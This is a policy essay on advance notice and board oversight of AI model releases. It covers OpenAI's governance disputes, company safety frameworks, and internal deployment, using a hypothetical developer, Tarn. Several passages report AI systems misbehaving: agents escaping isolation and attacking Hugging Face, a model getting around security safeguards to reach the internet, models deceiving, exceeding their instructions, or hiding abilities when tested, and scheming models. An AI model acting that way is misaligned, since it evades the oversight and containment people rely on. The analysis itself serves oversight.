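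### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

In 2022 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the business that built the models. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and two outsiders, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast that the board had no advance warning and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal). She wasn't surprised that nobody had told her. According to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, Toner had concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company.

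Altman has said he disagrees with Toner's recollection of events. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, replied to her criticisms in The Economist in 2024. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

That is a fair point about safety, since outside programmers could already use much the same model, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that the directors weren't told. Still, hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and a memo to the board in November 2022 would probably have changed very little.

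The test of GPT-4 in India is more serious because it bypassed a safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, separate from the board of directors, to review models before release. In 2022, months before GPT-4 came out, Microsoft tested an early version on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval.

OpenAI had advised against the test, according to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's summary of a New Yorker investigation. McCauley heard about the test informally after a board meeting, and Altman hadn't mentioned it. It isn't clear when Altman found out, because the same summary says OpenAI's leadership didn't know at the time. Microsoft told The New York Times in 2024 that the test used no OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

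Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, raised the India test when she testified for Musk. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, she said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

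The most serious allegation is that Altman gave directors false information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that at a meeting in the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from insiders, and Altman might have been careless or misinformed. But even an unintentional false assurance may do more harm than saying nothing, because directors who believe that a review has taken place have little reason to ask for another.

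Mira Murati described a similar problem among the executives. She testified that while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman wasn't truthful with her about whether a new model needed to go to the Deployment Safety Board (Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). She still supported his return after the board fired him in November 2023, because she feared the company would fall apart. If the chief technology officer couldn't get accurate information about which models needed review, the directors were unlikely to get it either.

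Altman defended his leadership when he testified in May 2026 (Fortune (2026)). The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026)). The claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't resolve the dispute over the briefings.

### What Delaware law already gives directors

OpenAI's nonprofit and its business are both Delaware corporations. Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets directors inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their position. If the company refuses, a director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company has to prove that the director's purpose is improper.

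This right would have helped Toner check the claim about the three enhancements, because she knew which approvals to look for. It would have helped much less with the India test, because a director can't ask for the records of a test she doesn't know about.

Delaware law also requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system for reporting information to them. This duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, which concerned a healthcare company accused of illegally paying doctors for referring patients. The Delaware Supreme Court later held that directors are liable only if they utterly fail to set up such a system or consciously ignore the problems it reveals, and shareholders rarely win these cases.

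Plaintiffs have done better when the risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received alarming test results for years. But the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news.

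Two years later, the Court of Chancery allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors to proceed, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and relied on managers to raise the subject when they saw fit. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

A court would probably consider model safety as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. The directors should therefore have a standing committee or agenda item for safety, and managers should have written instructions about what to report to the board. In both cases, the court considered whether the directors had made a serious effort to oversee safety at all, and did not decide how many days before a product launch they should have heard about it.

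Suppose Tarn's board reviews safety every quarter and meets on 20 April and 20 July 2027. That schedule would probably satisfy *Caremark*. But if nobody mentions Tarn 3 in April, the directors won't hear about the May preview or general access until July, seven weeks after the public gets the model.

The law also gives directors mixed incentives. A director who reads a warning and does nothing may be in more legal danger than one who never saw it, so some might prefer to receive fewer warnings. A fixed rule about what managers must send would make it harder for directors to avoid bad news and would protect those who act on it.

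### The agreements with Delaware and California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. The nonprofit kept control, including the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. Delaware's and California's attorneys general, who supervise charities, agreed not to object after securing commitments.

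OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. In 2024 it had four members, and its chair was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Executives were to brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns (The Decoder).

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the committee can halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The committee's interests extend well beyond catastrophes to what Kolter, in an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), called "the entire swath of safety and security issues".

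The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. This suggests that at least some releases can't go ahead unless the committee approves them. OpenAI hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't tell which releases these are.

As chair, Kolter may attend all meetings of the corporation's board and its committees, although he isn't one of its directors. He must receive everything its directors regularly get, and anything else they get about safety and security.

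This right entitles Kolter only to what the corporation's directors receive. If executives tell those directors nothing about a launch, as Toner says happened with ChatGPT, he gets nothing either. The approval right may fill this gap, but only if someone brings the release to the committee.

California's attorney general gets plenty of access to OpenAI but no notice of releases. Senior staff of the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's committees twice a year. The nonprofit must give him advance notice of any material change to the Safety and Security Committee's authority. It must also give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

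- a change of control of the corporation
- a change to the corporation's mission
- a material reduction in the nonprofit's rights over the corporation, including its sole right to appoint directors
- moving either headquarters out of California

Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. OpenAI must give California three weeks' notice before moving its head office to another state, but it doesn't have to notify California before releasing a model, even one that can break into hospital computers. Neither agreement works as an advance-notice rule for models, which makes sense because the attorneys general were reviewing a charity's control over its assets.

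The 21-day clause is nevertheless a good model for a rule requiring notice before AI releases. A notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the material facts, and one that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day. The attorney general can hire experts to review the notice and bill the nonprofit. If the same terms applied to Tarn's general access on 1 June, a complete notice would be due by 5 p.m. on 11 May. The agency that needs 13 days would find the danger to hospitals on 24 May, eight days before the release. If Tarn left out its cyber test results and supplied them a week later, the 21 days would start then.

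### How the committee has used its power

Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up releases on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and finds it encouraging. However, the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

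The committee may have played no part in OpenAI's best-known delays. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra, under the Preparedness Framework, its safety policy for such decisions. It had concluded this the night before, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)).

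OpenAI later confirmed that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company considered its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The committee may well have approved the release, but OpenAI's public explanations of the delay and the release don't mention the committee or the board.

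The company then cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. A strong committee would only partly answer this objection, because its members are still the company's directors.

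It is also unclear what the committee knew before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Not For Private Gain describes the earlier warnings. In May a team noticed that supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack, but hasn't said whether anyone told the committee about these events as they happened. The nonprofit is one of the defendants in the California Attorney General's suit over the attack.

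The committee may not have enough people to find such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. Kolter was also still the only director then who sat solely on the nonprofit's board, though the agreements required a second by late October.

### Which releases should go to the board

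OpenAI's experience suggests that a board notice rule can't rely on a model's capability alone. Such a rule would have treated ChatGPT as routine because it used an existing model, even though it made that model available to a vast new group of users. The rule also has to cover releases by partners, or a company could repeat the India test without breaking the rule.

The full board should hear in advance about the few decisions that could do the most harm or that the company can't reverse. These include the first release of a model that crosses a new capability threshold, any release that departs from the company's safety policy, any release over the written objection of senior safety staff, and the publication of model weights. A committee, which has more time for technical detail, can handle other new models, previews and releases to new groups of users, and can pass difficult cases to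 the full board. Minor updates can go on a list that directors read afterwards.

For Tarn, the rule might work like this, assuming that Tarn 3 is the company's first model to cross one of its own thresholds and that the preview is too small to need the full board:

| Step | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Partner preview on 3 May | Committee | By 19 April, 14 days before |
| General access on 1 June | Full board | By 18 May, 14 days before |
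| Publication of the weights on 1 September | Full board | By 2 August, 30 days before |
| Link to laboratory equipment in October | Committee | 14 days before |
| Cheaper version with no new abilities or users | All directors, on a list | At the next quarterly meeting |

The fourteen-day period is a judgement and does not come from Delaware law. It should give directors enough time to read a short file and question the safety staff, and it would rarely delay a company that plans its launches properly. The committee should be able to shorten the wait for an urgent safety fix.

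The executive who wants the release shouldn't decide alone which row of the table it belongs in. Tarn's head of safety could decide, and send doubtful cases to the committee. The list of minor updates then lets directors notice if something important was put in the wrong row.

The file should also contain the reviewers' signed decision, including any conditions and objections, so that directors don't have to rely on an executive's summary. With such a file, Toner could have seen at once how many of the GPT-4 enhancements the safety board had approved.

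One limit of a board rule, and a hard one to fix, is that directors mostly learn what the company already knows. Tarn's staff haven't noticed that Tarn 3 can break into hospital software, so they can't warn the directors. The committee could refuse to approve the release until outside experts had tested the model, but it would first have to suspect that Tarn's own tests had missed something.

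## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

Under company safety policies, a test result usually leads to a decision inside the company and rarely to notice for anyone outside it. Anthropic's policy used to require executives to tell the board before going ahead with a release, but the current version lets them tell the board afterwards.

### Three policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each judge for themselves whether a model has reached one of their capability thresholds. If it has, the company must have strong enough safeguards or explain in writing why the risk is acceptable.

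Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers models that could replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage important work, and the fourth covers AI that automates research.

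None of the four thresholds is about hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April. Anthropic says the policy isn't meant to cover every risk, and the company can hold back a model for other reasons. But outsiders can't tell from the policy when it would do so.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it sets two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting security flaws that matter in practice. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

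The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also takes a more tentative approach to models that might escape human control. A model reaches the first cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google sets an alert threshold below each level to give itself time to prepare.

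Companies revise these policies often, and OpenAI and Google may have changed some details since.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| Role of the board | Usually told after the decision | A committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them | No set role |
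| Notice to governments | None required | None required | Google "aims" to tell them if a model poses a serious risk that its safeguards don't address |
| Timing | Prompt notice after approval of a periodic report | Decision before release, no fixed date for telling the committee | Review before release, no fixed date for telling governments |

If Tarn's testers discovered on 20 April that Tarn 3 can break into hospital software, the finding wouldn't cross any threshold under a policy like Anthropic's. Under one like OpenAI's, Tarn 3 would probably be rated High, and Tarn's chief executive would have to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. Under one like Google's, Tarn would review the finding internally, but would plan to tell a government only if it thought the danger remained after its safeguards. Anthropic thought its safeguards for Fable 5 were strong until Amazon got around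 them, so a company that waits for its own safeguards to fail before telling a government may tell it too late.

Meta and xAI set their thresholds differently. Meta's threshold, in its framework of February 2025, is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might fall below it if attackers could do the same damage with a rival's model. Under xAI's policy of August 2025, a model with its safeguards on should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. That is easier to check than a phrase such as "significantly help", although xAI chooses the questions.

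### When Anthropic's board finds out

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions under that policy. Under an earlier version, they had to share any decision to go ahead with a release, along with the evidence, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The trust is an independent group that elects most of Anthropic's directors.

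That rule no longer applies. The two officials now approve a risk report covering Anthropic's models and safeguards as a whole. They then "promptly" share the report, their decisions and the staff's comments with the board and the trust.

The one important exception concerns the argument that releasing a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose the same risk. If this argument plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. A second opinion makes sense here because a company in a race will find this argument the most tempting, but the executives presumably judge for themselves how large a role it played.

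Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months rather than at each model release, and each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days earlier. If Tarn had the same policy and published a report on 15 April, the report might describe its models as of 16 March, the day after staff began using Tarn 3, and could probably leave Tarn 3 out. The next report might not appear until 15 October, four and a half months after general access. If Tarn 3 were significantly more capable than earlier models in the areas the policy covers, Tarn would also have to publish an analysis of the model's risks at release, but it wouldn't have to show the analysis to the directors first.

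The directors and trustees may well hear earlier in practice. Anthropic must brief the trust regularly on its plans, including training and test results, though the policy sets no dates. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. The board gets quarterly updates on staff reports that the company has broken its policy, and prompt notice if a serious report turns out to be true.

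In the earlier policy, Anthropic also promised to notify a US government body when a model needed more than the company's basic protections. Version 3.4 does not include this promise. Anthropic has since promised the government early access to its most significant models, but did so to settle the dispute over Fable 5.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: a threshold met by forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had crossed its threshold for automated research, a day after reporting in a system card that its newest model had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces these events through the company's documents.

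Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if AI helped double the pace of progress, so that one year brought as much as two years normally would. Because progress compounds, doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold.

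Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. With the baseline in the example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold (9^1.97) instead of 81-fold. AI progress probably can't be measured precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

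In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The next day, Anthropic amended its stock market listing documents to say it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, because a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as much as one it has observed. The two statements are compatible, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole. But the public learned that Anthropic had met the threshold from a document written for investors. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

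The policy attaches few deadlines to such a decision. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a model over this threshold if the public version leaves out important information. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and search them for signs of sabotage. If Anthropic finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That deadline doesn't apply to forecasts about future models, and the policy sets no date for telling the board about such forecasts.

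On 30 November Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's safety policy lets the company pause at any time but requires a delay only in narrow circumstances, such as when it has, or is about to have, a model over the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

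A forecast can give much earlier warning than a test. The EU's compute rule also relies on a forecast, but an official can check a compute estimate with simple multiplication. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public, saying they could help competitors, so outsiders know its conclusion but can't check it.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, describes a trust the company set up to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The five trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which lets them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority.

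These shares also carry a right to advance notice of certain key board actions that may materially affect the business or its organisation, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) is the most specific public account. Its pseudonymous writer, loops, read the charter that Anthropic adopted in September, before its listing. The account's examples are a transfer of most of the company's shares and the transfer of a sufficiently capable model.

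Transferring a model presumably means handing it over to someone else, so letting customers use it through an app wouldn't count. If that is right, the charter would entitle the trust to notice before Anthropic gave Claude to another company, but not before an ordinary release. It is less clear whether publishing a model's weights counts, because everyone gets a copy while the company keeps its own.

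Notice is useful to the trust mainly because the trust can act through the directors it elects. That check was weak in October, when one of the four board seats it could fill was vacant and the board was split between three trust-elected directors and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. He could have outvoted the trust's directors on a disputed release with the support of the investors' director and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

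Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The front pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, confirm that the trust generally elects a majority of the board. They also state that a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. They don't mention the trust's right to advance notice, and loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again just before the listing.

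Anthropic said in 2023 that, because the trust was an experiment, a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who could say no if safety and profit conflicted. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that she expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. The November pause could be an early test, depending on how long it lasts and how much revenue Anthropic gives up.

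### Tests that can't rule an ability out

A threshold only works if someone notices that a model has crossed it. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring it out.

Suppose Tarn 3 breaks into hospital software once in every ten attempts. A tester who tries once has a 10% chance of finding the problem, which rises to 65% with ten tries (1 − 0.9^10), and criminals can try thousands of times. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as giving the model several attempts and taking the best (Anthropic 2026). It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

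The first version of the policy also called for a safety margin, with tests showing that a model could grow sixfold in effective scale before it became dangerous. Anthropic found that its methods couldn't support such a precise prediction and dropped the number. It now has to argue its case from all the available evidence, which better reflects the limits of the science but gives outsiders less to check.

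Showing that a model is below a threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In August OpenAI delayed Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. A notice rule should probably also apply when a company can't rule out a dangerous capability. If notice is due only once a company is sure that a model is dangerous, a company with poor tests may never have to give any.

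Tests can also be less reliable when a model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would with real customers or hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden abilities. Anthropic's policy also warns that, at the research threshold, AI may be doing much of the research on which the risk assessment rests and could manipulate the evidence.

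In addition to testing its models, Anthropic monitors how staff use them, studies what happens inside them, and checks whether its own auditing methods can catch a misbehaving model. These methods should make it harder for a model to hide something, but they still depend on the company choosing the right things to examine.

### Companies that set and mark their own tests

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to assess how each company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

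Governance had the widest gap between the median score, 20%, and the score for the best practices combined, 75%. Most companies scored zero on having an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Policies often left unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

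The grades measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but that is a weaker excuse for governance than for testing, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an auditor without any new science.

A company can also change a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats those rules had to withstand. It argued that the dangers from such models didn't call for that protection. In July 2026 it revised the research threshold so that AI's contribution wouldn't count if it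 only offset a slowdown from other causes and left overall progress unchanged. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. Both explanations are reasonable, but the changes made the rules easier to meet.

The February rewrite went much further by separating what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet the second list by itself. Its earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had promised to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stop while others continue,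 the least careful ones will set the pace. Google likewise warns in its framework that its safeguards may do little for society unless other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic accepts some outside checks. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, the company publishes a log of the changes, and about once a year an outside reviewer assesses whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic also says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety case is good enough.

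In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with much the same access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with some. An embedded evaluator at Tarn could see the hospital result the same day as the staff, or ask why nobody had run the test. But Tarn's contract might forbid the evaluator from warning a regulator unless a law gave them the right to do so.

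## Models in use before any public release

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during testing or while only a developer's own staff had the model. A rule that requires notice a set time before general access would not have covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never opened to the public, or the tests in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Several proposals would tie notice to the start of internal use instead, or make a developer wait before using a new model to build the next one.

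### Claude Mythos Preview

Delaney and colleagues explain that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compares this with OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI was cautious because it couldn't foresee GPT-2's effects, whereas Anthropic knew which ability worried it and so could describe that ability in a notice.

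Government organisations tested Mythos Preview before the announcement, but no federal law required Anthropic to tell officials about it. California might have received some information by the end of March through its confidential summaries of internal use, depending on when Anthropic finished its assessment.

A rule requiring 30 days' notice would have worked very differently depending on the event it counted from:

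| Event | Date | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| Wide internal use | 24 February | 25 January |
| Partner access | 7 April | 8 March |
| General access | Never | Never |

The public first got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. Notice of that release would have been due on 10 May, 75 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

The January notice would have come early enough, but it would have left out the most worrying behaviour. That behaviour emerged only after Anthropic's 24-hour review, during monitored internal use, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. A release-day report could therefore describe the final model accurately and still understate the risk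 Anthropic ran in March. Notice at the start of internal use needs a follow-up a few weeks later, when the company has seen the model do real work.

That follow-up may have to come quickly. Delaney and colleagues think the internal-only period has shortened since GPT-4, when it lasted six months. The evaluator METR had access to GPT-5 for only three weeks before release, though OpenAI's staff may have had it for longer. A quarterly report could miss a period that short.

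### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The harm came from a test, so even a strict rule tied to a release date would not have prevented it.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. According to Not For Private Gain, they linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it, and agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. Yet by OpenAI's account, the victim had to tell the company it had lost control.

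A notice filed before the tests began would probably have achieved little, because OpenAI would have described the agents as isolated. A report would have been more useful on 27 June and 4 July, when staff had evidence that something was wrong. A better rule would require a developer to report within a day or two any sign that a model has escaped its test environment, whether or not anyone has been hurt, and to stop the test until it understands the cause. The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rule is similar, but its 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has good reason to believe that it has lost control.

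In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### Five points for notice

A staged release gives a rule several events to choose from. For Tarn 3, they would be:

| Step | Date | What changes in risk | What notice can still achieve |
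|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use | 15 March | The model can reach Tarn's code and systems | Outsiders can question Tarn's containment before the model leaves the company |
| Building the next model | 15 March, unless Tarn has to wait | Faults can pass into Tarn 4, and progress may speed up | Testers can check Tarn 3 before Tarn 4 depends on it |
| Partner preview | 3 May | People outside Tarn can misuse the model or its results | Officials can question the choice of partners and warn software makers |
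| General access | 1 June | Criminals can sign up too | Hospitals can install repairs, if the warning reaches them |
| Open weights | 1 September | Tarn can't recall the model, and users can remove its safeguards | Officials can object while Tarn still has sole control of the weights |

The first step can be riskier than it looks because staff may use a version without the usual safeguards. Delaney and colleagues call these versions "helpful-only" variants, and Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Mythos Preview in a virology trial. A Tarn employee could use one to attack a hospital in March, before any customer has the model. If the agency gets Tarn's file on 15 March and again needs 13 days, it finds the danger on 28 March, 36 days before the preview. It can then ask Tarn to restrict the unsafeguarded version to the few people who need it.

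Using a model to build the next one needs a separate notice because the danger depends on what the model is used for as well as what it can do. Charnock and colleagues list "privileged tasks" that shape a company's research or its basic systems, including generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. If Tarn 3 writes bad training data for Tarn 4, whether by mistake or because someone has tampered with it, the fault may persist long after Tarn retires Tarn 3. The notice should list the model's privileged tasks and explain who checks the results.

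By September, the agency would have three months of evidence from general access, but much of it would be about the model with its safeguards on. Some users will remove the safeguards once the weights are open, so the notice for open weights should include tests with the safeguards removed.

Most agencies could not read five full reports on every model. Tarn could send one full report in March, then short updates covering only what had changed and who was about to get access.

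### Telling governments before internal use

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made one of the most detailed early proposals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. It warns mainly that a company might unknowingly put a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own goals, to work on AI research, or might automate its research so successfully that it gains enormous power before the public or the government notices.

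Stix and colleagues expect companies to have less and less reason to release their best models, because a model that does AI research may be worth more as a private advantage than as a product. If that happens, companies under a rule tied to release would give notice later or not at all.

Apollo Research's "AI Behind Closed Doors" recommends that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Each company would also set up a board to oversee internal deployment and a team to monitor it, and would plan with governments for emergencies. The paper addresses these recommendations to companies, and suggests that governments could offer them access to energy and better security in return for information. A developer short of electricity might accept, but companies with the most to hide are the least likely to join a voluntary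 arrangement.

Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. California has since defined deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which makes that reading harder there. A legislature that wants notice of internal use should require it explicitly.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, contrast AI with fields in which regulators can see a product before it reaches outsiders, during development, when people understand its risks least. They also point out that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix released models. A model used only by staff doesn't get that scrutiny, even though it may shape later public products.

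The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has focused on research use. Its October 2026 framework would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). This would give the federal government a closer look at that use while the Super Intelligence Force decides how it should deal with developers.

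Such a rule would have to specify what companies measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic's August risk report said that its research overall had sped up by less than a factor of two. Both figures can be right, because writing code is only part of research, but a company free to choose its own measure could report whichever figure suited it. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are already asked to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but only in the model report, which isn't due until launch.

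### A wait before building the next model

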